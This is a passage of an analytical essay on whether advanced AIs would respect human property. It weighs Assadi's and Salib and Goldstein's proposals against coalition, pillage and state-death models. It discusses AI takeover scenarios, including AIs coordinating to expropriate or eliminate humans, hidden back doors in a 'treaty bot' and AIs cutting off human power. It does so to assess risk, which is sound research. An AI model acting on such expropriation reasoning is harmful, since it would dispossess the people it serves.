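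Assadi agrees that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, but doubts they will coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree when each has private information, or when neither can bind its future self to a promise. Sharing source code would solve these problems for a simple program, but a neural network is opaque even to itself. Two AIs might jointly build a third, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, to enforce their agreement. But one of them could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated partner might not be able to find.

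The capability gradient does help Assadi here, because an A AI might be no better than a human at telling an honest design from a rigged one. The C AIs may be able to read an A AI's mind quite easily, but the A AI has to trust their promise to rob only humans. It has the most to fear if they break that promise and is the least able to check it. If there were only two equally matched kinds of AI, each might be able to check the other, and only humans would have to guess.

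But the A AI's doubts protect the woman only if somebody needs its cooperation. If the AIs that can check one another also hold most of the power, they can exclude everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares may well be right that robbing humans would no more mark an AI as a thief than taking eggs marks a farmer as one. Even so, the C AIs' treatment of humans is evidence for the A AIs in Assadi's example, who want to know what happens to owners whom nobody needs any more, not whether the C AIs are honest traders. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the A AIs expect to end up in the humans' position or see themselves as a different sort of thing from humans.

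Assadi doubts that AIs would see humans as the natural group to exclude. Most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, don't lead to war, and he sees no reason why alliances shouldn't mix humans and AIs, or later set some AIs against others. He makes an exception for AIs that humans have denied all rights, because they would have an obvious common cause. He mentions the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804, after the slaves had won their freedom.

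### Ants, pigs and ice cream

Humans take what they like from animals, and so far no stronger mind has punished them for it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the dodo, whose property rights humans did not respect. Filan spent much of the interview on whether AIs would see humans the way humans see animals.

Assadi first answers, following Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. If ants understood wages, somebody would pay them to clean the insides of pipes. AIs and humans can talk. Filan replied that an AI might find talking to humans just as laborious, because humans couldn't understand the arrangements that mattered to it. Assadi then compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man could study Amazon's corporate structure for ten years without understanding it, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks people get to trade at the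 level they can understand, as long as both sides started out in the same property system.

Assadi leaves out the government, which also protects the ice cream man. If Amazon's staff took his cart, he could call the police, who are backed by a government stronger than Amazon. In a world of AIs, the strongest party might be the one that wants to take a weaker agent's property, and then nobody stronger could stop it.

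Pigs are a harder case for Assadi. They can't understand a joint-stock company, but Filan thought they had some grasp of not wanting to be killed. Humans kill them anyway, even though AIs much smarter than humans may be coming and might draw conclusions from how humans treat pigs. If fear of being next worked as Assadi says, it would presumably already be turning people vegetarian.

Assadi said that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, so humans owe them nothing in return. Filan pointed out that this doesn't bear on Assadi's argument, in which strong AIs spare humans because they fear still stronger AIs, not because of what humans do in return. Assadi partly disagreed, saying that he would be much less hopeful if humans were killing AIs. He added that pigs are unusually good to eat, while the material in human bodies is a tiny part of what humans control. This gives AIs less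 reason to kill people, but it does little to protect human property, which makes up most of what humans control.

Assadi's best reply was that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, while AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. Filan answered that the people who work on AI risk have thought about it a lot, and most of them still aren't vegetarians.

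Those researchers are the closest thing to a test of the idea, and their diet is evidence against it, but not strong evidence. One person's dinner has almost no effect on how future AIs will behave, so even someone who accepted the whole argument could eat the pork. A large coalition of AIs deciding what to do about all human property would affect future AIs' behavior far more, but a single AI deciding whether to join that coalition is in much the same position as the diner.

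### When humans have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property and contracts, but for a different reason. Their 2026 *Virginia Law Review* article begins with humans and AIs under today's law, where each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000 points. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

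Contract rights add small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Each trade earns both sides only 3 points, but they can trade again the next day, while a successful attack leaves nobody to trade with. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking. The model leaves out the possibility that later gains are worth less than earlier ones, and Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally mean more rounds before trading beats attacking. They also admit that both sides attacking remains a stable outcome, because neither wants to be caught off guard.

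This depends on AIs continuing to want something from humans. Humans can trade resources only until they have handed them over, so in the long run they have to offer labour. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might keep hiring people even after becoming better than them at every task. An AI limited by its supply of computer chips may prefer to pay a human to look after its servers and use its chips for something more valuable. But if energy is the limit, humans are using up what the AI is short of, and it gains more by taking over the power supply and letting them "starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein accept that AI rights will no longer keep humans safe if human labour becomes worthless to AIs.

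Intermediate agents therefore have opposite effects in the two proposals. In Assadi's, each level of AI between humans and the most capable AIs may add owners who fear being expropriated next. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on AIs needing to hire humans, which gives them a reason for peace, and each added level may supply workers who could maintain the servers more cheaply than a person and so remove that reason. An old bookkeeping AI could have both effects if it took the woman's last job and then objected when someone tried to take her field.

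The proposals also differ on AI progress. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, so that they don't become strong enough to stop needing people. Assadi's proposal depends on AIs expecting better ones to replace them. Humans could still build better AIs under such a ban, so the two proposals aren't strictly incompatible, but if a ban ended progress altogether, the best existing AIs would have no successors to fear.

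### Assadi's conditions and his odds

At the end of the interview, Assadi and Filan went over the argument's assumptions. There have to be many levels of AI, and most AIs have to expect to become obsolete someday, which in practice means that progress continues. Takeoff has to be slow enough for AIs to become part of the human system of property before they can do without it. The AIs also mustn't hate humans. Filan suggested that training AIs to care about human values might make hatred more likely, because an AI with random goals would hardly think about people at all. Assadi found this plausible, though he didn't believe it.

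Assadi puts the chance of something like human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10% if society follows his advice, and thinks it may be about twice as high if society doesn't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy and no longer depends on it.

These are rough guesses made during a conversation, and they don't measure the chance that humans will keep what they own. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of mixed human and AI states, and some people to lose their property in them, so the woman could lose her field even if he is right about extinction.

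## A game in which coalitions eliminate the others

The A AIs in Assadi's example will defend humans only if they take the treatment of humans as a sign of how they will be treated later. Economists have studied a game in which weak agents can be safe even though nobody makes that inference. Before joining a seizure, each agent works out who would remain afterwards and whether those remaining would then turn on it.

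Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin introduced the game in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published a revised version in 2008. They had in mind juntas and ruling committees, where no court or police force has power over the members. In their first example, everybody owns some guns, and a group with more guns can eliminate a group with fewer. The winners may then start eliminating one another.

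### The rules

Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Any coalition with more than half of the power still in the game can remove everybody else. Removed agents get nothing and never come back. When the removals stop, the remaining agents divide a single pie in proportion to their power. Acemoglu and colleagues support the proportional split with evidence from coalition governments, in which parties' shares of cabinet posts closely follow their shares of seats.

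Survivors get a share proportional to their power, regardless of what they owned before, so a rentier like the woman with the field could survive and still lose most of her property. The losers are left with nothing, unlike in games with divisible loot, where the strong can take part of what the weak own and leave the rest.

No agent in this game can make a binding promise. An agent may promise to share the resources with its allies after they eliminate the others, but it will eliminate the allies too if it then has the power to do so.

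A ruling coalition must have more than half of the society's power (the power constraint). It must also be self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group inside it both has a majority of the coalition's power and is itself self-enforcing (the self-enforcement constraint). Whether a coalition is self-enforcing depends only on the smaller groups inside it, so one can start with single agents, which are always self-enforcing because they have nobody to remove, and work up to pairs, then threes, and so on.

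If several groups meet both conditions, the one with the least total power rules. Any two majorities share at least one member. That member gets a bigger slice in the coalition with less total power, so it sides with that one. If no smaller group meets both conditions, everybody stays.

Coalitions of two almost always fail, and the only exception is when both members have equal power. If the members have powers of 4 and 5, the stronger member has a majority of the 9 units and can take everything.

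A coalition of three unequal agents can last because, if only two remained, the stronger would remove the weaker. Suppose agents A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5. B and C could remove A, but B would then be alone with C, so B refuses. A refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, and C can't win alone. All three stay, and the same is true of any three unequal agents if the strongest has less power than the other two combined.

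Here the agent with power 4 protects the agent with power 3 without liking or resembling it. Agents in this game already know how the others will behave, and they fear a seizure because it removes a counterweight, not because of what it reveals or makes normal, as in Assadi's argument. Dividing the agents into humans and machines would make no difference, since they consider only power.

### Three societies of four

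Acemoglu and colleagues consider a society of four agents with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker agents hold 12 of the 22 units of power, so together they can eliminate the strongest, and they will then be safe from one another. The strongest can't save itself by inviting two of them to eliminate the third, because it outweighs any two of them and would eliminate them next. The three therefore eliminate the strongest agent, and the weakest gets 25% of the pie instead of about 14%.

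The 10 might do better with less power. Acemoglu and colleagues note that an agent may want to disarm to reassure possible partners. In this case it would have to give up much of its power. At 8 the others would still eliminate it, but at 4.5 it would form a stable coalition with the 3 and the 4, and they would eliminate the 5.

Their next society has four agents, with powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weaker agents again have a majority, with 13 of 23 units, but if they removed the strongest, the agent with 7 would outweigh the other two combined, so those two refuse. The agents with 4, 7 and 10 can form a stable coalition, because 10 is less than 4 plus 7, and they remove the agent with 2. They gain little by it; the agent with 4, for example, goes from about 17% of the pie to 19%. The weakest agent loses everything because the other three balance one another without it.

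A footnote in *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) describes a society of four agents, with powers of 3, 7, 11 and 20, in which nobody is eliminated. The weakest agent is pivotal because, without it, the strongest would outweigh the two middle agents combined and take control, so neither of them will agree to remove it. The three weaker agents could remove the strongest, with 21 units of power against 20, but the agent with 11 would then outweigh the other two combined.

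When the other three agents have 7, 11 and 20 units of power, the weakest agent's fate depends on how much power it has. Below 2 units, it has too little to help the others counter the strongest, which takes everything. Between 2 and 4, all four agents stay. Between 4 and 7, the three weaker agents form a stable group without the strongest and remove it. One or two extra units can therefore determine whether the weakest agent loses everything or keeps its place.

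### Even gradients

Acemoglu and colleagues don't work through an even gradient, where the ratio between each level and the next is the same, so the results below are new calculations using their rule. Each capability level counts as one agent. They allow an agent to stand for a group that has settled its internal disputes and acts as one, which is easier to believe of many copies of one AI than of eight billion humans.

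With a step ratio of 1.5, three levels have powers of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and all of them survive because the top level has less power than the other two combined. A fourth level has a power of 3.375. The lowest three have a combined power of 4.75 and are stable, so they eliminate it.

With a fifth level, at about 5.06, the total is about 13.19, and the lowest three levels no longer have a majority. The second, third and fourth do, with about 7.13, and their coalition is stable, so they eliminate both the strongest and the weakest. The third and fourth would have preferred the weakest to the second as their ally, because the weakest would take a smaller share. Those three would have had a majority, with 6.625 units, but the fourth would then have outweighed its two partners by 3.375 to 3.25, so their coalition would not have been stable.

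With six levels, the third, fourth and fifth rule. With seven, the second, third, fifth and sixth rule, so the ruling group does not simply move up one place with each new level. The table gives the ruling levels for three step ratios, with level 1 as the weakest.

| Number of levels | Step ratio 1.1 | Step ratio 1.5 | Step ratio 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | all | all | 3 alone |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | all |
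| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 2, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |

The weakest level survives in eight of these fifteen societies and the strongest in only five. But the weakest does not survive in any of the societies with seven levels, even when each level is only 10% stronger than the one below. In that 10% case, the top three levels have just over half the power and are stable among themselves.

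At a step ratio of 1.7, adding levels helps the weakest agent up to a point. With three levels, the top agent outweighs the other two combined and takes everything. With four, it can't, because it has 4.91 units against the others' combined 5.59. Any smaller group drawn from the four contains one member that outweighs the rest of that group, so no agent will risk joining one, and all four stay. With six levels, the weakest survives and the second weakest doesn't, because the weakest takes a smaller share as an ally and is still just strong enough to be useful.

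The top level rules alone whenever it has more power than all the others combined. For three levels with powers of 1, r and r², this happens when r² is greater than 1 + r, so the step ratio r must be above about 1.618. With four levels, r³ has to exceed 1 + r + r², which raises the threshold to about 1.839, and with five it is about 1.928. Each further level raises the threshold a little, but it never reaches 2, so at a ratio of 2 or more the top level rules alone however many levels there are.

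So a long gradient can help only if the step ratio is below 2. For AI systems, that ratio depends partly on how far each system is ahead of the next. If the ratio is below 2, adding enough levels always leaves the top level without a majority, but the fate of the weakest agents then follows no simple pattern.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses one member. So if every agent in a society is safe and one more arrives, at least one agent will be eliminated.

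The agents in this game don't expect arrivals, so they can eliminate an agent they will later need. At a step ratio of 1.5, the lowest three levels benefit from removing the fourth. But if a fifth level later arrives with 5.06 units, it outweighs their 4.75 and takes everything. If they had kept the fourth level, the defenders would have had 8.125 units. Agents that expect stronger newcomers therefore have a reason to keep their strong neighbours. They have much less reason to keep the weakest, which adds only 1 unit to the defence.

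### Agents too weak to matter

Katja Grace argued that humans would be safer if the powerful were numerous. Acemoglu and colleagues found that, under majority rule, a group of nearly equal members is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63. A hundred nearly equal AIs would therefore end with 63 of them in control. The least powerful of the possible 63-member coalitions rules, so the 63 weakest AIs would remove the 37 strongest.

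This would be good news for humans who were nearly as powerful as the AIs, but not for humans who were far weaker. A short proof shows that an agent below a certain power always loses.

When any group of the other agents splits into two sides, one of them possibly empty, the stronger side wins by some margin. Suppose the weak agent has less power than the smallest such margin across all groups and splits. In any coalition of the weak agent and others, some or all of the others would end up ruling if the weak agent were absent. Those rulers are self-enforcing, and they outweigh the remaining others by more than the weak agent's power, so they keep their majority even if the weak agent joins the losing side. The coalition is therefore not self-enforcing, because it contains a self-enforcing majority that excludes the weak agent. The weak agent has no majority on its own, so it always loses.

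In the society with powers of 7, 11 and 20, the smallest margin is the 2 units by which the strongest agent beats the other two combined. A fourth agent with 3 units would have more power than that margin, but one with 1 unit would not.

Intermediate agents can narrow these margins. If the woman's class has 1 unit of power and faces two AIs with 2.89 and 4.91, the stronger AI beats the other by about 2 units, so her class can't affect the result and loses everything. Adding a group of uploads with 1.7 units cuts the strongest AI's margin over the uploads and the other AI combined to 0.32 units, and her class can reverse that result. With these four levels, which have a step ratio of 1.7, nobody is eliminated.

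A society with more agents has many more possible coalitions (twenty agents can form more than a million), and some contests between them are bound to be close. But a close contest only gives a very weak agent a chance of being useful. Its allies must also be unable to form a stable coalition without it, and must know everyone's power precisely enough to realise this. If the woman's class had a thousandth of the strongest AI's power, her allies would have to measure the balance to within about a tenth of a percent to tell that they needed her.

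### Uncertain fights

In a real conflict, the bigger side is not certain to win. In Polborn and Polborn's version of the game, an attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability aᵏ/(aᵏ + dᵏ). The exponent k measures how decisive an advantage in power is. A side with 60% of the power wins 60% of the time if k is 1, about 69% if k is 2, and about 96% if k is 8. Their game has three agents. One can attack another without finding an ally first, and the third can then join in or wait.

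When k is greater than 1, two remaining agents always end up fighting, because the stronger one's chance of winning is greater than its peacetime share. Agents that join a coalition therefore know they will have to fight their partner afterwards, but some join anyway. If three agents are equal and k is 2, two allies beat the third agent 80% of the time, and each then has an even chance against the other. Each ally therefore has a 40% chance of getting everything, which is better on average than the one-third share it would keep in peace.

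The agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5, who were all safe under the original rules, do badly here. Suppose k is 8. In peace the 3 has a quarter of the pie. If the 4 attacks the 5, the 3 will have to fight whoever wins. It has about a 2.7% chance of ending up with everything if it stays out and about 8.5% if it helps the 4, so it helps. The 4 then has about an 85% chance of taking the whole pie, compared with a third of it in peace, so it attacks.

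So the middle agent starts the war, and the weakest has to fight even though it would much prefer peace. Polborn and Polborn prove that if no agent has half the power and all three differ in power, the middle agent will attack the strongest in this way once power is decisive enough.

They find that stability is rare. No society of three is stable if k is below 1, and practically none is if k is above 20. In between, a small set of power distributions is stable, and this set changes with k. No distribution that is stable at k = 1.2 is stable at k = 3. They summarize the results as showing that stability needs large differences in power among all three agents. But when k is only slightly above 1, the stable cases have two weaker agents of about equal power who together barely outweigh the strongest.

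Polborn and Polborn keep the number of agents at three, and winners don't grow stronger from one fight to the next. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, studies many lineages that accumulate power over time and use it in conflicts over resources, again with uncertain outcomes. In the model, power and resources inevitably end up with a few in large societies with unchecked political competition.

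### Peace among the strong

Polborn and Polborn give an example in which destructive wars don't make the weakest agent safer. The three agents have 10%, 40% and 50% of the power, and k is 2.2. Each fight destroys part of the pie, and destroys more when the sides are evenly matched. A fight between the strongest and the weakest would destroy about 3%, while one between the two strongest would destroy about 38%.

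Without these costs, the middle agent would defend the weakest, because if the strongest defeated the weakest, it would attack the middle agent next. The middle agent's chance of ending up with everything is about 48% if it joins the defence and about 40% if it waits. With the costs, the two strongest would lose too much by fighting each other, so the middle agent is safe from attack and stays out. The strongest agent's expected share rises from 50% to about 52%, and the middle agent's rises from 40% to about 44%.

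Polborn and Polborn count this society as stable before they add the costs. Their formula suggests it is not, because the strongest agent could attack the middle agent first while the weakest would do best to stay out. The strongest would then have about a 60% chance of taking everything. Stability may therefore be even rarer than they report. Either way, the middle agent has the same reason to abandon the weakest.

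They compare the game to Rome in 36 BC, when Octavian moved against Lepidus, the weakest of the three men who shared power, and Mark Antony didn't intervene. Octavian later turned on Antony and defeated him, so the middle agent's calculation can also be wrong.

Stricter rules for removal can harm the weakest agent in a similar way. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that requiring more than a simple majority to remove the others doesn't necessarily make the ruling coalition larger. Suppose the agents again have powers 3, 4 and 5 and the original rules apply, with certain victory, except that a removal now requires more than 60% of the power. The 4 and the 5 together have 75%, so they can remove the 3. The 5 then has only about 56% of the remaining power, too little to remove the 4. Because the two strongest are now safe from each other, they no longer need the 3 and can take its property.

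The ability to make promises works the same way if only the strong have it. In the society with powers of 3, 7, 11 and 20, suppose that the agents with powers 11 and 20 can inspect each other's minds and bind themselves to share. They can remove the other two, which raises the 11's share from about 27% to 35% and the 20's from about 49% to 65%. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AIs. But if all four could bind themselves, the 11 would prefer a coalition with the 3 and the 7, where it would get about 52%, so the 3 is in danger only because it can't take part in the promises.

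### Changes that set off further changes

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended their reasoning from removals to changes of any kind, including changes to who holds power and how they make decisions. An arrangement can last even though people with the power to change it prefer another, because the one they prefer wouldn't last.

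They illustrate this with a country that could be an absolute monarchy, a constitutional monarchy or a democracy. The elite controls the absolute monarchy and would prefer a constitutional one. But a constitutional monarchy would give control to the middle class, which would then introduce full democracy, the elite's least preferred system. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

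This is the formal version of the fear of precedent. Strong AIs might prefer a world in which humans own nothing and every AI's property is secure, but still leave humans alone because that world would soon become one in which AIs rob one another too. The same fear can also protect unjust arrangements. In the monarchy example, it blocks the move from absolute to constitutional monarchy, even though both groups want it.

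It also requires the second change to be likely. The elite doesn't make the first change because nothing would stop the middle class from making the second once it had control. If the elite could write a constitution that nobody could amend, it would make the first change at once. Strong AIs that could take the humans' land and reliably stop there would be in the same position.

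## Games in which the strong take goods, and the partitions of Poland

In the elimination game, the losers end up with nothing, but a robbed owner often keeps something. Economists have also studied games in which the strong take only what they want or only what others will let them take.

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, describe a society in which everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Each agent can consume only a limited amount. A jungle equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which no agent wants something that it could take from a weaker agent or pick up unclaimed. An equilibrium results if the strongest agent chooses its favourite bundle, the second strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. Under standard assumptions about preferences, this is the only equilibrium.

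Suppose there are ten units of food, each agent can use three, and stronger agents take theirs first. One stronger agent leaves seven units and two leave four, so the weakest still gets its three. A third leaves it only one unit, and a fourth leaves it nothing. Adding stronger agents therefore never helps the weakest and can leave it with no food. Only the ranking matters, not the size of the gaps between the stronger agents, so a smooth gradient is no better for the weakest than a steep one with the same number of agents.

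The weakest agent does better when the stronger ones don't want what it wants. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a chief owns all the houses but cares only about gold, while some merchants own gold but each wants only a house. If the chief is weaker than all the merchants, they take the houses, and the chief can take the gold because none of them wants it. By the same reasoning, the woman could keep her field if no AI had a use for it.

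Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this equilibrium is efficient, meaning nobody could gain without somebody else losing, though a society in which one agent owns everything can also be efficient.

Without the limit on appetite, the strongest agent would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, though they accept that the desire for wealth has no obvious limit. An AI that can always use more land for solar panels may have no limit on either consumption or desire.

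They also leave out where strength comes from and what is lost by using force. Their main model has a fixed stock of goods, and they add production only in a limited form. Production matters in the food example because each new agent that produced four units and took three would leave one more unit for the weakest. AIs could well produce far more than they use, but that again depends on their appetites.

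The jungle also has no alliances, so the two weakest agents can't defend each other, even if together they are stronger than the agent robbing them.

### When wealth is power

In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist James Jordan allows alliances and removes the ranking. Any coalition can rob any less powerful one, and it always succeeds and loses nothing. In one version, a coalition's power is the total wealth of its members, so each robbery makes the robbers stronger.

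*Spatial Pillage Game* (Jung, 2008) restates Jordan's result for this version. In a stable distribution, each agent's share is either zero or one of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. No robbery can turn one of these distributions into another, but a single robbery can turn any other distribution into one of them.

For example, four agents could own 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the wealth. The richest could overpower either of the two poorest if no one else intervened. It would then own 5/8 of the wealth, more than the others combined, and could take everything. The other two agents can predict this, so they defend the victim. Together, the three defenders own exactly half of the wealth, which is just enough to stop the richest.

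The intermediate agents protect the weakest here because a robber who took the weakest agent's wealth would become too strong. This can protect even a very small owner. If six agents own 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, the two poorest have only about 3% each, but the others still have to stop the richest from taking either share, because the richest would then own more than half.

Four agents that own 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the wealth are not safe. The two richest can take everything from the other two and end up with half each. Or the three poorer agents can rob the richest and end up with 50%, 25% and 25%, which more than doubles the poorest agent's wealth. Both outcomes are stable, and Jordan's theory doesn't determine which will happen.

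An even gradient of wealth with a step ratio above 1 has only one agent at the bottom. It can't be stable in this game, because a stable distribution with more than one owner always has at least two owners with the smallest share. If we count wealth in units of that share, the total and every larger holding are even numbers, so the number of smallest holdings must also be even. A stable distribution can come close to an even gradient if wealth doubles at every step except the lowest, as in the examples with four and six agents.

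The balance has to be exact, though. If the agent with half of the wealth grows by 1% and the others don't, it will own about 50.2% and can take everything. Jordan added production to these games in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) and found that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient distribution. A looser kind of stability, which he called the legitimate set, can support them all under many measures of power. Still, humans and AIs are unlikely to get richer at exactly the same rate, so the woman would need a balance that survives unequal growth.

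The result also depends on how much wealth a coalition needs to win. *Majority rule with dollar voting* (Jordan 2003) studies a game in which it needs more than half of all wealth, not just more than its victims own. A distribution is then stable if one agent owns exactly half, or if the wealth is divided equally among a number of agents that is a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. This allows a few even gradients. For example, if each of three levels owns about 1.618 times as much as the one below, they own 19%, 31% and 50% of the wealth. If the ratio were slightly higher, the top level would own more than half and would take everything.

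*Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) describes a pillage game in which each member of a coalition adds a fixed amount of power to it, on top of the member's own wealth. If that amount is large enough, the bigger coalition always wins and wealth only settles ties. Eight billion humans would do well under this rule until AIs began copying themselves. Whether or not numbers count, a human and an AI with equal wealth are equally strong, so superior ability gives the AI no advantage in a fight. The jungle has the opposite fault, because wealth gives its owner no power.

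### Countries that survive but lose land

In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986), the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook study countries, whose leaders want more resources but care first about survival. They distinguish stability in which no country's existence is in danger from a stronger kind in which no country's resources are in danger either.

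In their theory, a country survives if it is essential, meaning that some losing coalition would win if the country joined it. A coalition wins if it has more than half of all resources. With shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the weakest country is essential, because the middle two have exactly half and need it for a majority. With shares of 40%, 35%, 20% and 5%, no coalition needs the weakest country for a majority, and the others can eliminate it.

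Being essential doesn't protect all of a country's resources. They are all safe only when one country holds exactly half of the total. The others then have no majority without it, and they will all resist if it tries to take more. Countries in danger can therefore protect themselves by giving the largest country enough to reach half. If the 40% and 30% countries threatened the other two, those two could give the largest a combined 10% and keep 20% between them. The largest would then hold half and lose interest in attacking them.

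By this standard, an even gradient protects the weakest better here than in the elimination game. With a step ratio of 1.5, the weakest country is essential with four, five, six or seven levels, although its resources aren't safe in any of these cases. In the elimination game with the same ratio, the weakest survives with four levels but not with five, six or seven. So the same gradient can save or destroy the weakest, depending on whether threatened agents can give up resources in exchange for safety.

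These deals may not need a court to enforce them. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, built a model without enforceable agreements and found conditions under which a balance of power preserves every country. They compared the model's world to the frictionless planes of physics, so its results may not carry over to real countries.

### Bystanders who step in

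The biologist Sergey Gavrilets's 2012 paper *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* models how our ancestors could have evolved to help the victims of bullies. In the model, stronger members of a group take food from weaker ones and have more offspring. Because group members compete to leave descendants, a bystander can lose when a bully gets stronger, even if the bully never takes the bystander's food.

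An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bully, a bystander and a victim have 4, 3 and 2 units of food, and their reproductive success is proportional to the square of what they have. The bystander has 9/29 of the group's success, or 31%. If the bully takes one unit from the victim, the bystander's share falls to 9/35, or about 26%. The bystander loses because, with squaring, an extra unit of food adds more to the success of someone who already has a lot. If success were proportional to food, the bystander would lose nothing.

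Gavrilets found that a tendency to side with victims can evolve because of this effect. Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013) quotes him as calling the benefits of helping "direct but delayed". The helper doesn't need to care about the victim or think about precedent.

Helping evolves in the model only if coalitions are very effective against bullies. The benefit of preventing a theft is also largest in small groups. If we add 97 bystanders with 3 units each to the invented example, the same theft reduces each bystander's share of success by less than 1% of its previous value, compared with 17% in the group of three. Each bystander would then prefer to let somebody else confront the bully. Grace hopes that a large number of powerful agents would make humans safer, and large numbers do make a seizure harder to organise, but they also give each agent less reason to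 stop one.

*Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (2008), an earlier paper that Gavrilets co-authored, presents a model with a threshold beyond which a group-wide alliance of equals becomes unavoidable. Larger brains and better social intelligence may have carried our ancestors past it. But people moved from egalitarian groups to hierarchical states as the first civilisations emerged, so the change was reversible.

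Potential victims can sometimes protect themselves without allies. In the model in *Avoiding the bullies* (2021), individuals choose whom to work with, and they can isolate bullies without a collective plan by refusing to deal with them. But the people in that model were nomads who held no territory. The woman's field would stay within an AI's reach even if she refused to trade with the AI.

### How three powers shared Poland

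In the models, agents of intermediate strength have a reason to stop a stronger agent from growing at the expense of the weak. In the eighteenth-century partitions of Poland, such agents instead kept up with the stronger one by taking Polish territory themselves.

Among Poland's neighbours, Russia was the strongest, followed by Prussia and Austria, which were both stronger than Poland. By 1771 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared that Russia would keep Ottoman land along the Danube. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia would take land from Poland instead. Prussia and Austria would take Polish land too, so that they wouldn't fall behind. In 1772 the three powers took roughly 30% of Poland's territory.

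Some invented numbers show why this worked for them. Suppose Russia, Austria, Prussia and Poland have 5, 4, 3 and 2 units of power. If Russia takes all of Poland, it will have 7 units, as many as Austria and Prussia combined, so they have good reason to defend Poland. But if the three divide Poland in proportion to their power, they will have about 5.8, 4.7 and 3.5 units. The ratios between them don't change, and nobody has to fight.

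Prussia's behaviour is especially discouraging. In 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Poland, which was trying to reform its weak government. The Poles adopted a new constitution in 1791, and Russia invaded the next year. Prussia refused to help its ally, then joined Russia in taking more Polish land in 1793. Austria, at war with France, took no part in this second partition. After a Polish uprising in 1794, all three powers divided the rest in 1795. Poland was then absent from the map of Europe for more than a century (Fazal 2022, *The Return of Conquest?*).

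The partitioning powers seem to have had little reason to regret the precedent. Prussia lost about half of its territory in 1807, including most of what it had taken from Poland, but this followed a defeat by Napoleon, who did not need the Polish example to think of taking land. Russia and Austria kept most of their gains for much longer. If Poland's neighbours feared being next, that did not stop them from partitioning it three times.

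The partitions also show how a weak owner can lose everything in stages. Poland kept most of its land in 1772, so the first partition looked survivable. Poland then tried to strengthen itself through reforms, which gave Russia a reason to act before Poland could defend itself.

### Which states disappear?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. She writes in *State Death* that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as there are now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

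Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. A buffer state needn't rank between its neighbors in power, and Poland was the weakest party. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer state and become stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to take it first. Other buffer states include Paraguay, which lost a war to Argentina and Brazil in 1870, and Korea, which Japan annexed after wars with China and Russia.

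Gavrilets's reasoning leads to the opposite result here, because a bystander who doesn't want a rival to gain from the victim can rob the victim first instead of defending it. The woman may therefore be most at risk if her field lies between the data centres of two AIs that don't trust each other.

Trade didn't save weak states either. African and Asian states with commercial treaties were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern states where the colonial powers had embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and it later conquered them. Fazal describes a hierarchy of recognition that signalled which states others considered acceptable targets. This hierarchy worked much like the dividing line that worries Grace, because European powers could conquer states on one side without making states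 on the other side feel threatened.

Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Lemke, in *How States Die*, counts a much wider range of political units as states and finds that strength is unrelated to state death. These findings suggest that a ranking of strength isn't enough to predict who will lose their property. They don't show that the weak can defend themselves, because many weak states may have had nothing that a stronger neighbour wanted.

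About half of the states that died violently after 1816 later regained independence, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of whether they would. Poland, which disappeared before the period Fazal studied, also regained independence, but only after all three empires that had partitioned it were defeated or collapsed in the First World War.

### Conquest since 1945

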